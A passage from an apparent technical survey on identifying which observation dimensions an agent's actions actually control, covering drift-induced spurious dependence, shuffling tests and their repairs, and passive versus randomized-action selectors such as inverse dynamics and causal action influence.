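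When the same step is compared across episodes, D and the action can remain dependent only if D varies between episodes at that step, which a perfect timer does not. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents the remaining time as an input. In one of their tasks, the agent can stay for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, but each further step after the jump costs 1. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump. Under this policy, in a 10-step episode, the timer and the action have h(0.1) = 0.47 bits of mutual information when all steps are pooled. At any given step both are fixed, so their mutual information is zero, even though the policy depends entirely on the timer.

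Because the policy reads the noisy signal D before it chooses action A, an analyst can compare A with the next reading instead of the current one. This removes the dependence within a phase if the noise is independent at each step, but not if it lasts for several steps, as in the earlier case.

### Why more data does not help

With 1000 pairs drawn independently from the two-phase example, the estimate for D has a standard error of about 0.03 bits and the estimate for S about 0.02. Since the true values are 0.32 and 0.12 bits, the selector will almost always make the mistake of ranking D first. With 100,000 pairs, the standard errors are a tenth as large, so the mistake is even more likely. With only 20 pairs, the selector would sometimes rank S first by chance.

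The estimate correctly measures how much D helps someone who does not know the step to guess which action the policy took. But an agent needs to know whether D would change if it acted differently. Papadopoulos and Psannis make the same point about their significance test. Two drifting series are dependent in the pooled data, so the test correctly detects a relation, but this does not show that one agent influences the other.

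*Information In The Non-Stationary Case* (2008) raises the stronger objection that when a stimulus is not stationary, the mutual information between stimulus and response is no longer well defined, though an estimate may still indicate how strongly the response varies with the stimulus. The objection applies to a single run that drifts and never repeats. Extending such a run adds new conditions and changes the quantity being estimated, much as lengthening the episode from 100 to 1000 steps raised the ramp's score from 0.03 to 0.19 bits. Episodes that restart avoid this problem because each one repeats the same drift, so the pooled distribution stays the same as episodes are added.

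Data with randomized actions or a record of the step number does help. The step number can be approximate. If the analyst divides the 1000-step ramp example into ten blocks of 100 steps and compares only within blocks, the average score falls from 0.19 to about 0.004 bits. Most of the remainder comes from the first block, where the ramp is steepest. Narrower blocks would reduce it further, but each would contain fewer pairs.

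### Recorded and hidden common causes

Every log of an episode contains the step number, at least implicitly, so elapsed time is a common cause that the analyst can hold fixed. Huang and colleagues use this advantage to handle common causes missing from the data. They assume that each one is either a smooth function of time or constant within each dataset, and they add the time or the dataset's number as a variable. Under this assumption and a form of faithfulness, they prove that two of the original variables have no direct causal link exactly when they are independent given this added variable and some subset of the other variables. The analyst doesn't have to know what the common cause is. If a laboratory warms up in the same way during every session, the time since the session began can stand in for the temperature.

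Whether to hold the time step or the episode fixed depends on how the cause varies. As with the delivery vehicle, matching time steps does not correct for daylight that differs between episodes. Holding the episode fixed does, if episodes are short enough that the light stays constant during each one, but it does not correct for a trend within the episode. An analyst cannot hold both fixed, because the log has only one pair for each step of each episode, but can instead compare nearby steps of the same episode if the cause changes slowly.

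Neither index helps with a cause that varies unpredictably from step to step. *Causal Discovery in Financial Markets* (2023), which uses a time index, notes that its method can capture a confounder that changes smoothly with time, but not a stationary one, whose distribution stays the same. The hidden variable C in Liu and colleagues' proof is stationary. In the earlier numerical example, the action and the distractor share 0.74 bits because both depend on C. Since C has the same distribution at every step, the action and the distractor also share 0.74 bits among pairs from any single step, so conditioning on time does not reduce their mutual information.

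Correcting for C without randomizing the actions requires measuring C, and an imperfect measurement corrects for it only partly. In the same example, correcting with a sensor that recorded C with noise of half C's standard deviation would reduce the shared information from 0.74 to 0.16 bits. The remaining 0.16 bits come from the part of C that the sensor missed, and collecting readings from more steps would not reduce them.

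## Why shuffling tests fail on drifting series and what repairs them

Even unrelated variables score slightly above zero bits in a finite log, so an analyst needs to know how large a score chance alone would produce. Analysts usually estimate this with a permutation test. They shuffle the signal readings so that each action is paired with a reading from a random step, recompute the score, and repeat this a few hundred times. If the real score exceeds at least 95% of the shuffled scores, they call the relation significant. When the variables are unrelated and do not drift, the test wrongly finds a significant relation about 5% of the time, which is its false-positive rate.

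### What shuffling removes

In the two-phase example, the action and the clock-driven signal D share 0.32 bits only because both are usually +1 in phase 1 and usually −1 in phase 2. Suppose the log has 1000 pairs, 500 from each phase. After a shuffle, each reading of D is equally likely to be paired with an action from either phase, so D is +1 about half the time in both phases. The shuffle removes D's trend, which was all that D had in common with the actions. The shuffled scores average about 0.0007 bits, and 95% of them are below 0.003 bits. The real score is more than a hundred times that threshold, so the result is significant practically every time.

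The shuffled logs show what scores to expect if D were unrelated to the actions and did not drift. A significant result rules out both being true, but drift alone may have caused it. A longer log does not help, because the shuffled scores shrink towards zero while the real score stays at 0.32.

If the analyst shuffles only within each phase, readings from phase 1 stay in phase 1, where 90% of them are still +1. The shuffled signal therefore agrees with the action 82% of the time, as the real one does. The shuffled scores centre on 0.32 bits, so the real score no longer stands out. The controllable variable S still stands out, with a score of 0.12 bits against about 0.05 after shuffling within phases.

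This repair changes the baseline for each score but not the score itself, so a selector that ranks dimensions by raw score would still put D above S. The selector has to rank dimensions by how far each one's score exceeds the scores it gets after shuffling.

### Agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often shuffling fails and how well several repairs work. They used two games in which each agent has two actions. In the public goods game, a social dilemma, one learning agent played against an opponent that never cooperated. In the congestion game, four learning agents advanced along a corridor, and their payoff depended on how many arrived together. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. For each of 100 random seeds, they ran six separate training runs and drew 20 ordered pairs of agents from different runs, which gave 2,000 pairs per game. The agents in a pair had never interacted,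 so every significant result was a false positive.

The score was transfer entropy, the information that agent Y's current action adds about agent X's next one:

T(Y→X) = I(X at t+1; Y at t | X at t).

The test compared it with 200 shuffles of Y's actions.

| Method | Public goods, one learner | Congestion, four learners | Public goods, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole run | 100.00% | 99.95% | – |
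| Shift the whole run in time | 100% | 98.2% | – |
| Drop the first 8,000 rounds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.80% | 8.20% |
| Shuffle within 32 blocks of training time | 5.25% | 5.50% | 9.80% |
| Condition on the block and shuffle within it | 5.05% | 8.55% | 20.25% |

When dropping the early rounds works, it works because the agents' exploration rate is constant in the rounds that remain. The smaller amount of data doesn't explain it, since a window of the same length from the start of the run gave 99.5% false positives in the one-learner game.

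A circular shift moves one series forward by a random number of rounds and wraps its end round to the beginning. The shifted trend no longer lines up with the other agent's trend, so the shifted scores are too low for the same reason as the shuffled ones. Papadopoulos and Psannis had expected the shift to account for the trend because it keeps nearly all of the series in order.

Shuffling within blocks keeps each part of the trend roughly where it was. Conditioning on time changes the score itself by holding the block number fixed along with X's current action. In theory, this removes the dependence, as the previous section showed, but only if the drift within each block is negligible. In the congestion game, the false-positive rate stayed at 8.55%, which Papadopoulos and Psannis attribute to drift that the exploration schedule does not account for.

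They also rebuilt the public goods game with four learners, and there every repair left too many false positives. Drift may be part of the reason. After the early rounds, a standard test classed 96% of the series from the one-learner game as free of drift, but only 44% of those from the four-learner version. Drift cannot be the whole explanation, because more of the congestion series passed the test (57%), yet they gave more false positives than the four-learner series when dropping the early rounds was the only repair. The cause of the continued drift in the four-learner series is unknown.

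### What the repairs can miss

A test that never found anything would have no false positives, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also planted real links. In each round, with a set probability, they replaced X's action with a copy of Y's previous action. At a probability of 4%, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of the links in the one-learner public goods game and conditioning on time detected 58.0%. In the congestion game the figures were 89.0% and 61.0%. Shuffling the whole run flagged every pair in the public goods game whether the probability was 0% or 32%, so it could not distinguish real links from spurious ones.

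With the early rounds dropped, the test detected 48.5% of the same links in the public goods game. That comparison is less fair because agents near the end of training almost always repeat one action, so a copied action carries less information.

Block shuffling did worse than dropping the early rounds when the real influence was itself slow. Here the researchers added agents that ignored everything they observed and cooperated less and less often as the run went on. The learners saw how many agents had cooperated in the previous round, so these agents could influence them without being influenced in return. Dropping the early rounds detected 57.5% of the links from these agents to learners, while block shuffling detected 43.2%. Block shuffling preserves the slow decline in every shuffled copy, so influence that travels through the decline raises the shuffled scores along with the real one.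 It could miss the influence of a robot's actions on its progress readout for the same reason, since distance travelled builds up slowly over many actions.

Block length matters little as long as the blocks are short enough that the series drifts little within each one. In tests on 200 pairs, four blocks gave 78% false positives and eight gave 16.5%, while every setting tried from 16 to 256 blocks gave between 2% and 5.5%. But the rate rose to 31.75% in artificial series whose probabilities moved appreciably within a block.

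Another possible repair is to condition on more variables, which can work if one of them absorbs the common trend. Conditioning on the actions of one or two further agents, which drifted in the same way, left all 2,000 pairs significant. A two-valued action carries little information about which round it came from, so holding it fixed does not hold time fixed. Conditioning on a precise clock channel among a robot's sensors would work much better. Replacing each series with its step-to-step changes reduced false positives to 5.0%, but it answers a different question, namely whether changes in one agent's actions predict changes in another's.

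### From training runs to episodes

The drift in these experiments happens once, over the whole of training. In a log from a trained Walker, the policy is fixed and the drift restarts with every episode, so the percentages in the table do not predict what would happen on the Walker. The 8,000-round cut-off does not apply there either. Dropping the first 500 steps of each Walker episode would remove most of the ramp's rise, but also the part of the episode in which the robot has to do the most varied work, gaining speed and balance.

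The cause of the failure does carry over, because the failure occurs even without agents or training. Papadopoulos and Psannis generated independent series of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one fell from 0.50 to about 0.02, and the ordinary shuffling test flagged all 2,000 pairs as dependent. When they held the probability constant at the same overall average, the test flagged 5.8%. Plain mutual information between unconnected agents was also significant in all 400 pairs, so the failure was not specific to transfer entropy. An analyst who pooled Walker steps and tested I(A;D) by shuffling them all together should expect the same result for the ramp.

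### Accidental drift and repeated drift

Statisticians have known a version of this problem for a century. Yule (1926) found that unrelated time series often have large correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated the equivalent problem in regression, which economists now call spurious regression.

The classic case is the random walk, a series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. More sophisticated measures of dependence have the same problem. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) examines distance correlation, which in principle is zero only when two variables are independent. Between independent random walks it averaged about 0.5, whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. At 5,000 steps it exceeded 0.3 in 1,644 of 2,000 simulated pairs. Between the random steps themselves,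 before summing, the average was 0.025. Zhu and Xie also proved that as such walks get longer, the probability that an ordinary permutation test wrongly rejects independence tends to one.

Independent random walks drift in random directions, so the ordinary correlation between two long walks is as likely to be negative as positive, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Averaged over 100 independent episodes, it would usually be within 0.1 of zero. In the noisy ramp example, the correlation between torque and signal was also 0.49, but it has the same sign in every episode, so its average stays at 0.49 however many episodes are included.

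Averaging a dependence score over episodes removes the effect of accidental drift, but not of a trend that repeats in every episode. Even for accidental drift, this only works if the score can be negative. Mutual information and distance correlation are never negative, so their average over many episodes stays well above zero. Pooling the raw pairs from all episodes before computing the score reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because random walks that all start from zero spread out as the episode goes on, and that growing spread is itself a repeated trend.

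One remedy for a repeated trend is to include time in the analysis. Wu, You and Zou (*On spurious regressions with trending variables*, 2016) simulated pairs of independent series that each followed a straight line plus noise. When they regressed one series on the other, the relation was significant in essentially every pair. When they added time as a predictor, it was significant in only about 5% of pairs.

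That result assumed that the noise was independent at each step. When each noise value kept 90% of the one before, the regression with time still had a false positive rate above 40% at 100 observations. Wu and colleagues also had to model the persistence of the noise to bring the rate below 7%. Sensor noise on a robot often persists, so an ordinary test on a single episode would be unreliable even after the ramp's average curve is subtracted.

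### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists who study reward learning have argued over the same problem. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. An option's action value is the reward the animal can expect from it, which researchers estimate from the animal's past choices and rewards. Several groups reported that many neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, fire in proportion to one of these values. But action values change slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly for unrelated reasons.

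Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons whose firing rates followed random walks and compared them with the action values of an unrelated simulated learner. The standard analysis classed 42% of them as action-value neurons, though chance should give just under 10%. It classed the same share of simulated neurons that really did follow the values as action-value neurons. The analysis made similar errors on real recordings from unrelated experiments, where 36% of neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats appeared to encode the values of a task the animals had never performed.

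They fixed this by swapping sessions, counting a neuron as an action-value neuron only if its firing follows the values from its own session more closely than it follows nearly all the values from other sessions. They applied this test to 214 neurons that another group had recorded in the basal ganglia, the set of brain structures that includes the striatum. The standard analysis classified 32% of them as action-value neurons, and swapping sessions reduced this to 3.6%. The stricter test is less sensitive, detecting only 29% of the simulated action-value neurons compared with 42% for the standard analysis, but that loss seems too small to explain the drop in the recordings.

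Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied by reanalysing their own earlier recordings from 27 rats in 383 sessions. They first checked each method on simulated neurons that had no relation to the task but drifted about as much as the real ones. An ordinary test classed more than 10% of these as action-value neurons, instead of the 5% expected by chance. Swapping sessions gave about 5%, as did three methods that compare the real data with artificial behaviour or artificial firing records. On the real recordings, those three methods found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every region except one part of the striatum. Session swapping found somewhat fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several regions, including other parts of the striatum.

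Shin and colleagues argue that session swapping was too strict for their data. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better option changed sides at each new block, so the values in one session tended to resemble or mirror those in another. A neuron that truly followed the values in its own session would also correlate with the values in many others, and session swapping would fail to detect it. Walker episodes resemble one another much more closely than these sessions do, so the objection is even stronger for them.

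Both results can be correct because the two teams analysed different recordings. Drift could account for most of the apparent action-value neurons in the data Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein examined, but it does not account for all of them in the rats Shin and colleagues recorded. More recently, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reported that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice is enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons. The action values in that study also come from a learning model and change gradually from trial to trial, so the analysis needs the same protection against drift.

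Both sides of the dispute found that shuffling firing records within reward blocks still gave too many false positives, although block shuffling worked in the one-learner public goods game and the congestion game. This is probably because reward blocks begin when the experimenter changes the odds, regardless of how fast a neuron drifts. Firing and values can both change considerably within one block. Shuffling also destroys the resemblance between a neuron's firing on one trial and the next.

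### A recipe for episodic data

Unlike a single long run, an episodic log has many readings from the same step. To test a signal at step 200, an analyst can pair the action at step 200 with the signal at step 201 in each episode. The analyst then computes the score for these pairs and compares it with the scores after shuffling the signal readings among episodes. Every shuffled reading still comes from step 201, so the ramp is at the same height in the real and shuffled pairs.

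Papadopoulos and Psannis tried the equivalent with training runs. They estimated transfer entropy at each round from 50 separate runs of the public goods game, or 30 of the congestion game, and averaged the estimates over all rounds. The test flagged 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the first game and 2 of 30 in the second, while the pooled score flagged 100% and 99.3% on the same runs. Thirty tests are too few to show that this beats block shuffling, and each one used dozens of complete training runs, which take far more computation than episodes from a trained policy.

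To test all steps together, the analyst should swap whole episodes, for example by pairing the actions of episode 7 with the signal from episode 12, step for step. Harris (2021), in *A test for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries*, notes that such a test does not require the series to be linear or free of drift. Swapping whole episodes also preserves noise that persists from step to step. Shuffling each step separately and adding up the scores would break up that noise, so the shuffled totals would vary too little and false positives would return. The method needs enough episodes. Three episodes allow only six arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is one in six, while five allow 120.

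Both comparisons assume that the episodes are independent and that their order carries no information. That is reasonable for a fixed policy with random starting poses, but it fails for a log that spans training, because the policy and the sensors may have changed between early and late episodes. In that case the analyst should swap only between episodes recorded close together under the same version of the policy.

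Both also need actions at the same step to vary between episodes, so neither works on the open-loop controller from the previous section. If the policy has little randomness, they may miss real control.

A significant result may still come from a common cause that differs between episodes, such as daylight. Harris's test can correct for a recorded cause by removing from the signal whatever that cause predicts linearly. When the test compares two episodes, it has to remove what each episode's record of the cause predicts. Harris shows that using only one record can create a spurious negative correlation.

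A significant result may also arise because the policy reads the signal. Redrawing the actions from the policy's own probabilities may not solve this, because the redrawn actions may be inconsistent with what happened next. Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, dealt with a similar problem in a task where a stimulus appears only after the subject has stopped pressing a button for a random interval. They redrew each interval only from values that would have led to the same press earning a reward. In 1,000 simulated sessions with a subject who could not see the stimulus but pressed at ever longer intervals, their test gave 45 false positives, close to the expected 50. Doing the same for a Walker would require the policy's action probabilities and a model of how the joints respond to each torque, but an analyst who can run the robot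 again with randomly chosen torques does not need either.

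## How methods for selecting observations score a progress signal

A passive selector works from a log of what the behaviour policy did, without anyone intervening to set the actions. Liu and colleagues compared the five passive selectors below. They let each one keep exactly as many top-scoring dimensions as the robot's true state has, so any errors came from the ranking.

### Scores that leave out the current state

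The simplest selector pairs each action with a reading and computes I(A;D). In the earlier examples, this inflated the scores of a ramp (0.19 bits) and of a distractor with a hidden cause (0.74 bits). The selector can also keep a controllable dimension, such as a progress readout, because of a confounder. In a trained Walker's log, the distance covered rises with time much as the ramp does, so it shares information with any torque that drifts.

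Random actions remove that accidental help. Suppose a readout starts at zero and changes by the latest action plus noise, each independent with a variance of 1:

D at t+1 = D at t + A at t + noise

After 200 steps, the readout is a sum of 400 such terms. The latest action accounts for 1/400 of the readout's variance, so it provides only about 0.002 bits of information about the readout. The selector could easily drop the readout even though every action changes it.

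A variance selector doesn't use the actions. One version scores the variance of the readings themselves. Liu and colleagues seem to use this version, since they attribute some of its errors to marginal variance carrying no information about the hidden cause. This score depends on the units. A Walker that covers 20 metres at constant speed produces a distance readout with a variance of 33 in metres and 0.000033 in kilometres, while the noiseless ramp has a variance of 0.06. The ramp therefore ranks below the readout in metres and above it in kilometres.

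The other version predicts each next reading from the current observation and scores a signal by the variance of its prediction errors. A noiseless ramp scores zero because its current value determines the next one. The readout above scores 2, and a channel of pure noise with a standard deviation of 2 scores 4. A selector that keeps the highest-scoring signals would correctly drop the ramp but prefer the noise to the readout. A signal with a hidden cause would get the same score even if that cause stopped affecting the actions.

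### Whether conditioning on the state helps

Conditional mutual information asks how much the action adds to a prediction that already uses the current observation O:

I(A at t; D at t+1 | O at t)

To estimate it, an analyst trains one model to predict the next reading from the observation and another that also receives the action. If the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the score is

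½ log₂ (error variance without the action / error variance with it).

For the readout above, the error variance falls from 2 to 1, so the score is 0.5 bits instead of 0.002. Conditioning removes the accumulated effect of earlier actions, which hid the effect of the latest one. A one-step score can still miss a slower effect. For example, if torque changes speed after one step and distance after two, distance scores zero.

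Liu and colleagues found that this selector often failed, and concluded that conditioning "still cannot remove spurious dependence created by action-correlated distractor dynamics". This is wrong as a general statement, because if the observation contains a noiseless ramp, the ramp's next value is already certain and the action adds no information about it.

Even when the observation does not reveal the time, any signal that actions do not affect has a true score of zero if the observation contains everything the policy used, as with the Walker's posture and velocity earlier. This holds whether the signal follows the clock or a hidden cause.

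The score is inflated when the action carries information that the observation lacks about the time or a hidden cause. In one version of the two-phase example, the policy follows an internal clock that the log does not record, and the noise in the clock-driven signal D is independent at each step. The controllable variable S matches the action 70% of the time.

| What the observation reveals about the phase | Score of D, bits | Score of S, bits |
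|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| One reading of D, which is right 90% of the time | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| The phase itself | 0 | 0.04 |

Conditioning on one noisy reading removes most of the spurious score, but D still ranks above S.

Similarly, when the hidden cause C keeps its value from one step to the next, the distractor's current reading serves as the imperfect sensor of C described earlier, and its score falls to 0.16 bits. If C instead takes a new independent value at every step, as Liu and colleagues' proof allows, the current action carries no information about the next reading and the score is zero. The distractor in that proof defeats a selector that compares actions with readings from the same step, but not necessarily this one.

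Estimation error probably explains much of the failure Liu and colleagues observed. In their setting with 50 distractors, 28 are random processes that resemble real sensors in scale and rhythm but share no cause with the actions, so their true conditional score is zero. The selector was also almost as inaccurate in a control experiment without a hidden cause as in the experiment with one. A learned model can overfit, and small errors in two predictions may exceed the difference the selector is meant to measure.

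### The gradient of a forward model

A forward model f predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The gradient selector scores dimension i by how strongly its prediction responds to a small change in the action:

score of i = average of ‖∂fᵢ(o,a)/∂a‖₁

The double bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute responses to each component of the action. The correct gradient is 1 for the readout above and 0 for a ramp. But the model learns from the log, where actions can help predict the time, so it can learn a nonzero gradient for a ramp even though the action has no effect on it.

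In the earlier example of a noisy 1000-step ramp, if the policy follows its own clock, the best linear prediction of the ramp from the torque alone has a slope of 0.55. Adding the ramp's current reading as an input reduces the slope to 0.10. Adding a noiseless clock as well reduces it to zero.

The conditions are similar to those for conditional mutual information, but the gradient also requires the action to vary when the observation is fixed. Suppose a deterministic policy always applies a torque A equal to half of a noiseless ramp R. The predictions "next value ≈ R" and "next value ≈ 2A" then fit the log equally well, but their gradients with respect to A are 0 and 2. Conditional mutual information is zero in this log for every dimension, including those the action controls.

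The score also depends on units. Expressing the ramp as a percentage multiplies its gradient by 100 unless the analyst rescales the dimensions first. Because the score averages absolute values, positive and negative errors in the learned gradient do not cancel, so even an irrelevant dimension usually scores above zero.

### Recovering the action from its results

An inverse dynamics model predicts the action taken between two observations. Hutter and Hansen (2022), in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models*, note that the dynamics and the policy together determine such a model, so it reflects the policy's behavior as well as the effects of its actions.

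The theory behind this selector comes from Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. They define an exogenous-block MDP, where MDP stands for Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Its hidden state has an endogenous part s, which actions can affect, and an exogenous part ξ, which changes by itself:

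P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(ξ′ | ξ)

"Block" means no two hidden states can produce the same observation, so an ideal decoder could recover s from the observation. The two parts also start independently.

Predicting the action between consecutive observations is not enough to learn that decoder. Two distant squares of a grid never both follow from the same square in one step, so a one-step model loses nothing by merging them. Efroni and colleagues avoid this by predicting the whole sequence of actions, or path, that led to an observation. Their algorithm draws a path v uniformly from a list, follows it without reacting to observations, and records the observation x at step h. For such a path,

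P(x | v) = q(x | s, ξ) P(s | v) P(ξ),

where q is the probability that the hidden state produces x. Bayes' rule then gives

P(v | x) = P(s | v) / Σ P(s | v′),

with the sum over all paths on the list. The exogenous factors appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel.

A ramp cannot help this model because the algorithm learns a separate decoder for each step and so compares only observations from the same step. The algorithm assumes nothing about how the exogenous part changes, but it requires the endogenous dynamics and starting state to be nearly deterministic. Efroni and colleagues stress that the factorization holds for paths fixed in advance but not for arbitrary policies.

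### Pooling steps, and what the policy may depend on

In *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) pool all steps of a single long run. Their model predicts the first action from the current observation and the one k steps later, while a penalty keeps the learned state as small as possible. They prove that the best possible prediction depends only on the endogenous states if the policy ignores exogenous information. In *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information*, Islam, Tomar and colleagues (2022) make the same assumption and call such a policy exo-free.

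Uniformly random actions meet this condition. A trained Walker also meets it if its torques drift only because its posture and velocity change and the model observes both. Given that endogenous state, the ramp adds no information about the torque. A policy that follows an internal clock violates the condition because elapsed time is exogenous.

A small calculation shows how badly the ranking can fail. Let a velocity follow

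v at t+1 = 0.5 × v at t + A at t,

and let the torque again be 0.5 g(t) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The observation contains v and a noiseless ramp g. With k = 1, the two velocities give the torque exactly, and the ramp scores zero. With k = 3, the later velocity mixes three torques with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the first one is hard to recover and the time becomes a useful clue.

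Liu and colleagues score a dimension by setting it to zero in both observations and measuring the rise in mean squared error, with k = 3:

score of i = error with i set to zero − error with all dimensions

For the best linear model in this example, with inputs shifted to average zero, removing the ramp raises the error by 0.0067 and removing the velocity raises it by 0.0036, so the uncontrollable ramp ranks first. Without the shift, the increases are larger, at 0.078 and 0.021, because replacing a ramp that averages 0.80 with zero distorts nearly every prediction. The longer horizon that the theory requires has made the selector depend more on the policy.

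Liu and colleagues trained their version on data from the sine-wave policy, which depends directly on time. That policy does not meet the condition in Lamb and colleagues' theory, so the version's errors do not contradict the theory.

A policy that reads the distractor also violates the condition. In the earlier two-phase case where the policy chose actions from D, a model can predict the action from D alone with 90% accuracy. Islam and colleagues point out that the representation must include anything that influences the policy's actions. Conditional mutual information handles this case correctly because the current observation includes D's current value, and once that is known, the action adds no information about D's next value.

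Redundant sensors cause the opposite mistake, a score that is too low. If the model divides its weight evenly between two identical velocity sensors, removing one raises the model's error by only a quarter as much as it would if the sensor had no duplicate. A progress readout can likewise go unselected when other dimensions already reveal the action.

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) also trains a model to predict actions. It treats this training as a bias towards learning what actions do, which doesn't guarantee that the model recovers the full dynamics.

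### When the exogenous signal never returns

Pooled methods may also need assumptions about the exogenous signal. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) studies an agent that cannot restart. Its algorithm, STEEL, repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Because the controllable dynamics are deterministic, the controllable state eventually enters a cycle, so STEEL can collect many observations of the same controllable state at well-separated times.

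STEEL requires an exogenous process that can reach any state from any other, has no fixed period, and mixes within a known number of steps, meaning that its distribution comes close to its long-run form from any starting point. A ramp that never returns to its earlier values fails the first requirement. A ramp that restarts every 1000 steps does return to them, but it fails the second requirement because it has a fixed period.

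The violation matters less for signals that level off. The ramp in the Walker example is within 1% of its ceiling after 1000 steps, so waiting would remove most of the problem in practice. A step counter, however, keeps rising. STEEL decides whether two batches of observations show different states by trying to train a classifier to separate them. If the classifier can use the counter, it can separate early from late observations of the same state, and STEEL may record one state as two.

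Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, assume that no exogenous state occurs only at the start of a run, which again excludes a ramp that rises once. They also identify a failure that occurs even with random actions. On a chessboard where every action moves the agent to a square of the other colour, no starting square leads to both a black and a white square in the same number of steps, so an inverse model may merge squares of different colours at any horizon. Adding a forward model of the learned state fixes this. In a maze with periodic dynamics, the method learned a usable decoder in 19 of 20 training runs with the forward model and 1 of 20 without it.

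The colour of the square is a kind of clock, because the starting square and the number of steps determine it whatever the agent does. The repaired method can assign that information to the exogenous part when this makes the controllable state smaller.

### Causal action influence and empowerment

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, compute conditional mutual information separately for each state s:

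C(s) = I(A at t; D at t+1 | state at t = s)

Causal action influence, C(s), measures control in each state separately, whereas the selectors average over states. A robot arm can move an object only when the two are close enough to touch, so C(s) is positive in those states and zero elsewhere. If C(s) is 0.5 bits in one state out of 20 and zero in the rest, the average is 0.025 bits, and a selector that ranks by averages could miss the arm's control over the object.

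The measure C(s) describes a causal effect when the state includes every common cause of the action and the next reading, D′, because then P(D′ | s, a) = P(D′ | s, do(a)). Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the policy also gives every action some chance in state s, C(s) is zero exactly when no choice of action can change the distribution of D′. If the policy also ignores the state, the average of C(s) equals causal strength, which measures how much cutting the arrow from action to reading changes the joint distribution.

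In practice they train a model of P(D′ | s, a) on logged data and evaluate it with uniformly drawn actions. These draws intervene on the model, not on the world. If the log omits the phase in the two-phase example, the model learns that D matches the action 82% of the time. Uniform draws then give 0.32 bits of apparent influence, although the true influence is zero. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge that training on another policy's data can bias the model, but they obtained better models by using all their data.

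Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent could send to its future state through its actions:

E(s) = max over π of I(A; future state | s)

Here π is the distribution used to sample actions, and C(s) for a single dimension cannot exceed the one-step version of E(s). Empowerment is causal by construction when it is computed with the correct response probabilities under intervention. In the two-phase example, this gives 0.12 bits for S and zero for D, but probabilities learned from the confounded log give 0.32 bits for D.

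Even a correct empowerment value does not produce a mask, because it is one number for the whole state. Adding 100 independent clock channels would leave that number unchanged, so it could not be used to identify them. Lamb and colleagues add that practical empowerment methods often train inverse models without requiring a policy that ignores exogenous information, which exposes them to the errors described above.

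In the table, a selector is fooled if it favours a signal that actions do not affect or misses one that they do affect. The entries assume enough data and accurate models.

| Selector | Clock-driven ramp | Progress readout | Signal with a hidden cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with actions | Fooled if the actions drift with time | Depends on drift; can be fooled by random actions | Fooled if the cause affects the actions |
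| Variance of residuals | Depends on noise and units | Depends on noise and units | Depends on noise and units |
| Conditional mutual information | Not fooled if the state reveals the time or everything the policy used | Not fooled if the effect appears within one step and actions vary given the state | Fooled if the action reveals the cause and the state does not |
| Gradient of a forward model | Same conditions, but actions must also vary given the state | Same conditions, if the action changes the average reading | Same conditions, but actions must also vary given the state |
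| Multistep inverse dynamics | Not fooled if the policy ignores both the time and the ramp, and the model sees the endogenous state | Depends on whether other dimensions already reveal the action | Can be fooled if the cause affects the actions |
| Causal action influence | Not fooled if the state includes every common cause | Not fooled in states where the action has an effect within one step | Fooled if the state omits the cause |

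## Testing influence by randomizing the actions

The passive selectors all depend on the actions the behaviour policy took. An analyst who can run the robot can choose the actions instead, for example by drawing each torque uniformly between its limits.

### What randomizing removes

When a random number generator sets the torques, they no longer depend on elapsed time, hidden causes such as daylight, or the signal itself. The knee still responds to the torques, and the ramp has the same values as before.

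Random actions allow two kinds of test. The first relates each action to the readings that follow it. It ranks the signals correctly in the two-phase example but barely detects a readout that builds up over 200 steps. The second compares readings from whole trajectories recorded under two different policies. If no action affects a signal, its distribution is the same under every policy, even one that takes the signal as input. A difference between the two groups therefore shows that actions influence the signal, and the effects of many small actions can add up within a trajectory.

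The second test works with any two policies, not just one that applies random torques, provided that the choice of policy for each episode is unrelated to the conditions. If an engineer records one policy all morning and the other all afternoon, the readings of a sensor that warms up during the day will differ between the groups, and the test will wrongly indicate that the actions influence the sensor. Running the two policies' episodes in random order prevents this. A simulator that restarts identically each time doesn't have this problem.

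### Interventional Boundary Discovery step by step

Liu and colleagues use the second approach. They first record 80 baseline trajectories of 200 steps each with their probe policy, the untrained sine-wave policy described earlier. They then record 80 more in which every torque at every step is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, for a total of 32,000 steps.

For each observation dimension, the procedure reduces a trajectory to its mean absolute change over h steps:

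Δ = (1/K) Σ |o at step kh − o at step (k−1)h|, summed over k = 1 to K, with K = 200/h

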